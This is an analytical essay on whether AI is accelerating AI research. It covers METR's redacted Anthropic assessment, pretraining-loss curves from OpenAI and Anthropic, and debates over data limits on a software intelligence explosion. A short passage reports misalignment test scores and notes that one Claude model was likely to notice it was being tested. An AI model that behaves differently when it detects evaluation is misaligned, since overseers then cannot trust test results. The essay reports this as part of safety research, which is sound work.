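Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

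The redactions matter especially for forecasts of self-improvement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on whether a shortage of data or chips will slow progress soon, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind it. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

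Anthropic says the redactions in METR's report were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons later asked about them. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, declines to provide the unredacted report, and accepts that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

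### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR describes the guess as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on a figure.

The 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted, according to a quotation in the forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

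Training uses only part of a developer's research compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI-assisted researchers can test more ideas, so Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and experiment compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's direct contribution. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

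This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on records of what it did. If it is right, AI still caused some of the extra spending on compute by making experiments more worthwhile. But a developer with a fixed supply of chips couldn't add compute in response, so part of the acceleration would not carry over to a software intelligence explosion.

### Did Anthropic get the gains from reasoning models late?

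In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration may have little to do with AI researchers. The industry's best scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models accounted for that change. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

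Each company's pace therefore doubled once, but at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale RL on reasoning a year later.

Scores for unreleased models help to rule out one alternative to a lasting acceleration, which is that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos, the model line that succeeded Opus as its largest, and otherwise improved at the old pace. Public models alone left this possibility open, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the internal models make it untenable. Including their scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

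Suppose scores used to rise by 15 points a year, then rose by 29 in one year. That could be a one-time jump of 14 points on top of the old pace, or a lasting increase to 29 points a year. Scores from later models can distinguish the two, because after a one-time jump they would go back to rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic's later internal models kept improving too fast for a one-time jump to explain their scores.

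There may have been both a leap at Mythos and a faster pace afterwards. dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart and found that this combination fits well if the later pace is 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change starts ten weeks later. There are too few models, and the error bars are too wide, to tell from these fits which account is right.

The internal data doesn't count against nostalgebraist's explanation, though, because that explanation also predicts a lasting increase in pace. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024. If Anthropic got the same gains a year later, its internal models' scores should also keep rising at a faster rate.

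The future pace of progress will be better evidence of the cause, because a new training method could raise the pace once, while acceleration from research done by AI should continue as the AI improves. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. That would favour research done by AI as the cause, but the public scores are too noisy to confirm it.

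Because reasoning RL comes after pretraining, another test is whether pretraining also sped up. METR saw internal measures of both stages, and OpenAI has since published pretraining-loss records for its own models.

Both explanations could also be partly right. Reasoning RL might have started the faster progress in late 2025, and AI's contribution to research might have become the main cause in 2026. METR's public conclusions are close to this. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted without much help from coding agents, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted doesn't show that AI became the main cause. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking it did.

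### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that they would need to be very roughly ten times as fast.

The calculation first separates training compute from software, since a model's overall capability depends on both. METR found that training compute wasn't growing any faster than before, so software has to account for the entire acceleration. For example, suppose that of every 10 doublings of effective compute, 4 used to come from growth in training compute and 6 from software. If the total rises to 20 in the same time and training compute still supplies 4, software has to supply 16, about 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra estimates 2.5x to 3x for this step, then widens the range to 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

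Software progress in turn depends on both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. These multiples depend heavily on labour's share.

| Labour's share of research effort | Labour needed to double the pace of software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
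|---|---|---|
| One third | 8x | 27x |
| One half (Cotra's assumption) | 4x | 9x |
| 55% (Greenblatt's model) | 3.5x | 7.4x |

The required uplift is smaller if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 6.25 times as much labour if only labour grew, but 2.5 times as much if experiment compute grew by the same factor.

Cotra's last step allows for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when progress is faster. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the extra labour needed to keep up the new pace has to come from AI. Cotra thinks several months of this have raised the necessary uplift from 4–9x to perhaps 10x, but says a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

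The growth equation shows how uncertain this step is. With a returns parameter of 1.2 and half the weight on labour, if software is half a doubling ahead of where it would otherwise have been, keeping the same pace takes 1.8 times as much labour. That raises the necessary uplift from 4–9x to roughly 7–16x. If software used to double every six months and now improves 2.5 times as fast, it gains that lead in two months. After a year, it would be three doublings ahead, and the necessary uplift would be about 200x.

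Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like a 200-fold uplift, so AI labour probably didn't drive the doubled pace for the whole year. This is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Alternatively, the difficulty of finding improvements may be rising more slowly than assumed here, in which case the returns parameter is higher than 1.2.

### What staff say about their own productivity

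Cotra points out that a tenfold uplift is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In October they said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa.

METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the survey, which covered model use, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its wording, and the difficulty people have in estimating such effects. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raised similar doubts about an earlier fourfold productivity figure, asking what the question had been and how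 long people had spent answering it.

Employees may also mean something different by "12 times faster". In Cotra's calculation, a tenfold uplift means researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. That is worth more than having ten people on the same project, because a team has to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. A researcher who runs a dozen agents at once might report a 12-fold gain but have a much smaller uplift in Cotra's sense.

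The agreement between 10x and 12x adds little support to either number, because the calculation could easily have given 4x or 30x and the polls didn't measure the same quantity. It is safer to conclude that if AI caused most of a doubling in overall progress while compute grew as before, researchers must be getting considerably more than twice as much done.

### Does this make an intelligence explosion more likely?

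The assessment surprised some people who study this question closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) makes a large update towards AI automating AI research soon, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He makes only a moderate update towards a lasting intelligence explosion, because that depends on the strength of each link in the feedback loop.

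Davidson now thinks the first link, from more capable AI to more research labour, is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores seems to have produced a large increase in labour.

The second link is from labour to total research effort. Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the extreme view, held by some economists, that extra labour makes little difference without extra chips. This assumes that labour growth sped up and compute growth did not. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more likely. Progress might also depend on scale-dependent algorithms, which can't be tested using a year in which training compute kept growing.

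Davidson updates least on the last link, from research effort to better AI. Some recent progress came because improvements had become easier to find, as with RL, rather than because developers put in more effort. That suggests research effort improves AI more than Davidson had thought. The more of Anthropic's acceleration someone attributes to reasoning RL, as nostalgebraist does, the more they should update on this link instead of the first.

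Faster progress doesn't show whether the acceleration will last, because a one-time jump in labour can double the pace for a while even if the returns parameter is below 1. Davidson says it "still could go either way", and expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if there is no explosion.

### Data or research?

The public version of the assessment describes AI's contribution mostly as help with research. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and they now try far more ideas. METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggest that such contributions could come soon.

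The assessment gives no figure for the contribution of AI-generated data. It also doesn't break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by training stage. Such a breakdown would show whether most of the gain came in pretraining, where AI can rewrite text, or in RL, where it can build environments. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes shows that METR had access to measures of pretraining and RL and to the training compute in each area. But those measures wouldn't necessarily separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms.

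Not all of the 80% can be attributed to the research route either, because some of the work that AI speeds up, such as building RL environments, produces training data. dprkay also sees a possible sign of distillation in the public scores. Excluding Mythos, Anthropic's models have recently improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's output, which could explain part of their progress but not Mythos's.

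Data from outside suppliers could also have contributed. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in 2025, and that spending would have come in almost exactly the period when METR found faster progress. If human experts supplied most of the value in those environments, part of the acceleration came from buying human knowledge, and sustaining it will require buying more. If the suppliers used AI to build the environments, better models would have increased the supply of training data without extra research by Anthropic's staff. dprkay notes that the timing would then depend partly on when suppliers got access to better models.

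## Pretraining-loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's public findings lack a breakdown by training stage. Pretraining loss can supply part of that breakdown because it measures the base model, before RL starts. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss records within two weeks of each other in late 2026.

### What pretraining loss measures

A base model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a loss from these probabilities, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the model reads the first three words, the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%. The model's pretraining loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average loss over all the tokens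 in a test text. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. Reasoning at length before answering doesn't lower it either, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). If two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, the difference probably arose after pretraining.

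### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The test text is a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) is the source for most of the exact values below and for the scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
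|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

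Most of the earlier period's decline in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's base models had therefore nearly stopped improving before they sped up, which makes the speedup look larger.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that research became seven times as productive. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) removes 20% of the loss above the floor. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would then take about 6 times as much effective compute if the floor were zero, and about 90 times as much if it were 0.5. Estimating a growth rate for software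 or the returns parameter therefore requires data beyond the loss record.

### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
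| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test texts, so only the trends are worth comparing. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November model. But the earlier models are dated by release, while the November model has not been released. Ending the comparison at Fable 5.2 instead would halve the recent fall. Techkoll reports that METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly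 flat.

These figures bear on nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply got the benefit of reasoning RL a year after OpenAI. RL can't lower pretraining loss, so a faster fall in 2026 would mean something else contributed too. The evidence for a faster fall is weak because it depends heavily on one unreleased model.

### Gains that came after pretraining

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At the 4.5 points per doubling of training compute that Cunningham and colleagues use, that gain is equivalent to about 30 times as much training compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scores 10.5 points higher.

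This is some of the best evidence that AI-generated data has made a large difference to frontier models, since the attempts a model learns from in RL are its own output. AI-generated data's share of the gain was probably high, but its irreplaceable share is unknown. People may have written many of the problems and the checks, and the loss figures don't show whether human solutions could have produced the same improvement. We also can't credit all 22 points to training on attempts. Epoch AI points out in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that over the same few months, developers began to use more RL, have models write out their reasoning, and spend more compute on each answer.

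The gain may also have been narrow. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived, and that these models improved two to three times as fast as others. All three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check answers. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that set-up in RL. Its data also includes only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

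More recent figures suggest that post-training still contributes to scores. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. An unreleased Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but scored 3.6 points lower.

### Kaplan's objections to a limit based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record to support a proposal that developers set common limits based partly on loss, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it to set limits, which 机器之心 describes in detail.

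First, loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse, so a loss limit between the two would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Kaplan's second concern is that developers could make their loss look worse without harming the finished product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or add a second training objective, and customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, but could still be extremely capable. The published figures predate any limit on loss, so developers had little reason to distort them. Later figures might be less trustworthy if a limit came into force.

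A limit on pretraining would encourage developers to put small base models through much heavier RL, making progress depend more on models' own attempts and on the environments that score them. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify the effect of a flaw in even one of them. In automated tests of four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time, the one with the weakest base model scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the one with the strongest scored best (2.67). Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

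### Why the capability indexes didn't jump

Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows OpenAI's finished models suddenly improving much faster in 2026, as we might expect if its base models had done so. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points, but the actual difference was 27.

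METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Benchmark scores can rise because models predict text better or because they make better use of extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and more from better base models in 2026, while its overall pace stayed similar. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its reports.

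Some support for this comes from OpenAI, which found that models get better at complex reasoning without writing it out as their pretraining loss falls, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Giving every model the same small number of output tokens would test this directly. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should show little progress from GPT-4o to o3 and a clear break from that trend in 2026.

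### What caused the 2026 break?

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used the larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime for a few bigger runs. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without insisting that it is what happened, and thinks METR should have included it.

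This account explains both the long flat stretch before 2026 and the fall after it, which counts in its favour. If it is correct, the break is a poor guide to the future, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

Larger training runs seem to matter less at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan adds that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run. Total computing power still matters because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use a lot of it.

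Better data could also explain the fall in loss, and some of that data may be AI-generated. Neither company has published the training mixtures behind its curve. A model trained on more text that resembles the test will predict the test better, whether or not it is more capable in general, which is why Patel and Han didn't compare their models by loss. Since OpenAI tests on code, adding more code to the training mixture could alone lower the loss. If AI wrote much of the held-out code, training on AI-written code could lower the loss further, and part of the fall would then reflect a closer match between the AI-written code in the training and test sets.

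AI may also have helped to find better algorithms. According to 虎嗅网, one OpenAI researcher said the key insight in their pretraining work for GPT-6.2 Astra came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and another said an idea of theirs worked only after Codex suggested a change. These are anecdotes, but finding better algorithms is the part of research that matters most here. The timing fits the later models better than the start of the break, because work on a model released in early 2026 must have begun before March 2026, when OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. By October they completed 46%.

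The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 950 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss per token of 0.95 instead of 0.90. This could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Anthropic's loss also fell on a different test text, which makes it less likely that the fall is purely an artefact.

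Of these explanations, only AI-generated data and AI-discovered algorithms could let each new model help improve the next. Larger training runs need more chips, and a backlog of human research runs out. The published curves fit any of these explanations, but OpenAI could test most of them with models and records it already has.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | Plotted against training compute, the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones |
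| Fixed problems and stored research | Most of the changes date from before 2026, and the fall in loss slows once OpenAI has applied them |
| Better or synthetic data | An older training recipe gets most of the gain when it uses the new data and the same compute; removing the AI-made part shows how much of this it supplied |
| AI-found algorithms | Records trace the most valuable changes to agents, and the gains grow as the agents improve |
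| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks or disappears on new test texts, with loss calculated per character instead of per token |

Raschka has asked for a plot of pretraining loss against training compute. Separate losses for several kinds of text would be nearly as useful. If loss fell sharply on OpenAI's code but hardly at all on novels or legal opinions, the most likely cause would be a change in the training mixture.

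### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

Pachocki expects AI itself to become a major source of pretraining advances, based on a comparison with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for over a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's Slack threads. Pachocki says we could "conceivably" see a similarly rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

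OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At METR's estimate of the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the pace before 2026, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68. So even if the threshold is real, when OpenAI would reach it depends on what caused the speedup.

The threshold is a guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mathematics also has an advantage over pretraining research, because checking a proof by computer takes much less computing power than testing a new training method. However, each pretraining experiment produces a clear score, and AI agents have done their best research on problems with such scores.

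Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that base models are already good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. It could then find better training methods even if developers agreed to hold pretraining loss where it is.

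## Expert arguments about what happens beyond human-level data

Nobody has yet seen AI improve itself after human data stopped helping, because people can still teach the best models something in most fields. Predictions about that stage therefore rest on argument. The most detailed argument is a September 2026 essay for Forethought by Tom Davidson, who tried to find data bottlenecks that would stop a software intelligence explosion from accelerating and came to think they would only slow it down.

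### Davidson's three phases

Davidson expects AI to match people at AI research first. A software intelligence explosion may follow inside developers' data centres, and after that AI would learn to do the other work in the economy. He divides data problems into quantity, quality and coverage, which apply differently to each phase.

| Phase | Main data problem | Effect Davidson expects |
|---|---|---|
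| Automating AI research | Little data on skills such as choosing good experiments | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | No human data better than the best human work, and no human writing on new techniques | A slowdown, probably by less than a factor of two |
| Spread through the economy | No data on how people do most jobs | Most work in competitive industries automated within a year of the explosion |

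He worries least about the quantity of data. Datasets have grown by orders of magnitude, which can't continue on fixed hardware because training on ten times as much text takes ten times as much computing power. But forecasts of an explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, where models reach the same ability with less compute and less data, so the forecasts don't depend on datasets growing. Researchers can also reuse one dataset for any number of experiments.

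But much of the past gain in efficiency may have come from better data, so his argument still depends on whether data can keep improving.

### The human-quality ceiling

So far, developers have improved their data by bringing it closer to the quality of the best human work. They filter out material far below that level and use rewriting to produce more material near it. They also pay experts to produce new material. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Mercor, a marketplace for credentialed experts, reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Davidson warns that such revenue figures overstate how much expert work goes into training, since they include platform margins, ordinary crowdwork and customers other than AI developers.

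Beyond human level, there is no existing data to collect, so AI has to construct it. It can use iterated distillation, or build environments that reward software better than any that exists. Both methods use computing power that developers don't need when they hire a human expert, such as a banker, to produce training data.

Some data is already better than human level. An expert can set a problem that no person can solve but whose answer they can check, so any correct solution is better than what people have produced. Davidson therefore expects data quality to keep rising past human level, though improving it will take more resources.

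He also points out that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for years. If progress hasn't slowed there, which he finds plausible, the effect is probably small. But AI-made data has gone furthest in mathematics and coding, where answers are unusually easy to check, so steady progress in those fields is weaker evidence about research planning or management.

### The paradigm tax

Today's models can work well with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote to explain or use it. They would have learned much less from the original paper alone. A technique that AI invents, a new programming language or a new way of organising research will have no such literature when it first appears. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability the paradigm tax. Because of it, a model that matches human researchers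 on existing techniques could fall behind them on techniques it invents.

The argument assumes that AI will still be a slow learner at that point. Davidson defines the start of an explosion as "AI-human parity", when a company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. AI would reach parity through its numbers, speed and broad knowledge, while remaining weaker in other ways. Language models are currently trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, and Davidson expects much of this inefficiency to last into the early part of an explosion.

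A model that learns slowly will pick up little about an unfamiliar technique from a few AI-written papers added to its training data. The developer would have to generate a whole literature showing the technique in many settings, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Better learning algorithms would also help, as would models that learn more from the material they are given while they work. A company could instead avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones. With each option, progress is slower than if the literature already existed.

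The tax could eventually become an advantage, a point Davidson credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. People also have to relearn their field when it changes, and nobody has years of experience with a new technique. An AI that learned well enough could read everything about the technique at once and practise with thousands of copies of itself.

Davidson guessed that at parity, people and AIs together would do about ten times as much research work as people alone, which would make overall AI progress roughly twice as fast. Cotra's later estimates for Anthropic are almost the same. But METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. So either a large uplift comes well before parity, or the estimated uplift is too high.

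### Does the handicap stay constant?

Davidson's conclusion depends on data problems lengthening each step of an intelligence explosion by a similar proportion. He imagines AI taking four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems add 50% to each step, the steps take six months and a month and a half, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

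In the growth equation, a constant handicap lowers c, while one that grows with each step acts like a higher β. Davidson argues that the handicap is constant because AI above the ceiling can't draw on better human data at any step, so the loss doesn't affect the second step more than the first. That is true of the loss, but the size of the handicap depends on how much effort it takes to replace the human data, which could change from step to step. The first superhuman demonstrations might take twice as long to produce as human ones, and the next generation's four times as long.

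A growing handicap stops acceleration only if it grows faster than the steps would otherwise have shortened. In Davidson's example, the second step is four times as fast as the first, so the handicap could rise from 1.5 times to almost 6 times and the second step would still be shorter. In the earlier growth models, a much smaller rise would stop acceleration.

| Starting point | Length of each step compared with the last, without a handicap | Growth in the handicap per step that would end acceleration |
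|---|---|---|
| Davidson's example | 25% | 4x |
| Chan and colleagues' average estimates | 76% | 1.3x |
| Worked example with r = 1.2 | 93% | 1.07x |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Davidson's steps are big jumps in ability and the others are doublings of software efficiency. Still, if r is only slightly above 1, a data handicap that grew by more than about 7% with each doubling would end the acceleration.

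There are good reasons to expect useful training data to become somewhat harder to generate and check as models improve. A test suite can check a short program in seconds, but confirming that a new training method works at frontier scale can take months. Models also succeed less often on harder problems, so those problems need stricter verifiers. In many self-training experiments, gains have levelled off within a few rounds. But a more capable model is usually a better checker, and a more efficient one can generate the same data on fewer chips. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

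Davidson describes the paradigm tax in two slightly different ways. In his summary, every new paradigm starts without a literature, so the tax recurs at about the same level. In his full argument, better learning techniques eventually eliminate it. Progress could accelerate in both cases, but human writing would gradually become less relevant. If it covered 90% of what an AI researcher needs to know at first, then 60%, then 30%, the tax would rise at each step, even if it later levelled off. With r close to 1, progress could slow for a while, and an observer might conclude that the explosion had failed.

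Forecasts could also underestimate how fast progress will accelerate, if data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling and past trends already include that difficulty. For example, suppose each step would take 90% as long as the last, but worsening data adds 5% each time. Forecasters would then measure each step as taking 94.5% as long as the last. If the added difficulty stops growing once AI passes the ceiling, the ratio returns to 90% and progress accelerates faster than they expected. Davidson mentions this possibility but thinks a single slowdown is more likely, because collecting existing data is quite different from constructing new data.

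Developers' records could help settle this. A developer could calculate, over several generations of models, how much computing power went into making the data behind each fixed-size gain in mathematics. If that amount stayed level or fell while models surpassed most mathematicians, it would support Davidson. If it rose by a larger factor each time, the β version would be more likely, at least in mathematics, where checking is easiest.

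A separate experiment could measure the paradigm tax. Researchers could remove all text about an established technique, such as Mixture of Experts (in which only part of a network processes each token), from a training corpus and train a model on the rest. They would then give the model the original paper and compare its research with that of a model trained on the full corpus. The amount of AI-written tutorials and code needed to close the gap would indicate the size of the tax, and repeating the experiment with newer models would show whether it was falling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement between experts to the lack of strong evidence.

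### Research skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, thinks data will slow self-improvement before AI gets anywhere near the ceiling. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills people learn through experience, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research agendas, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips in them. An AI that learned more efficiently wouldn't solve the problem, because the experience isn't in any dataset.

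Reed doubts that recording people at work would fix this quickly. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough recordings. The first attempt to train on them would probably fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Reed expects such delays to add several years to the process. He also thinks even a very good automated researcher would be worst at finding new paradigms.

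Part of this list matters less for a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't require AI to make chips. Davidson replies to the rest that the work AI has to learn is work AI developers do themselves. They can see where a model fails at research, have it write demonstrations and tests for that skill, and get help from their own experts. At parity, people would also still do the parts with the least data, because they would have the biggest advantage there.

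This is a good reply for skills that produce a visible result within days, but a weaker one for research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. A commenter on Davidson's essay argues that taste has to be relearned as the frontier moves, and that relearning it from a few new results requires something close to human sample efficiency. If so, the explosion may need a sample-efficient learning algorithm before it can start, whereas Davidson expects the explosion to produce one.

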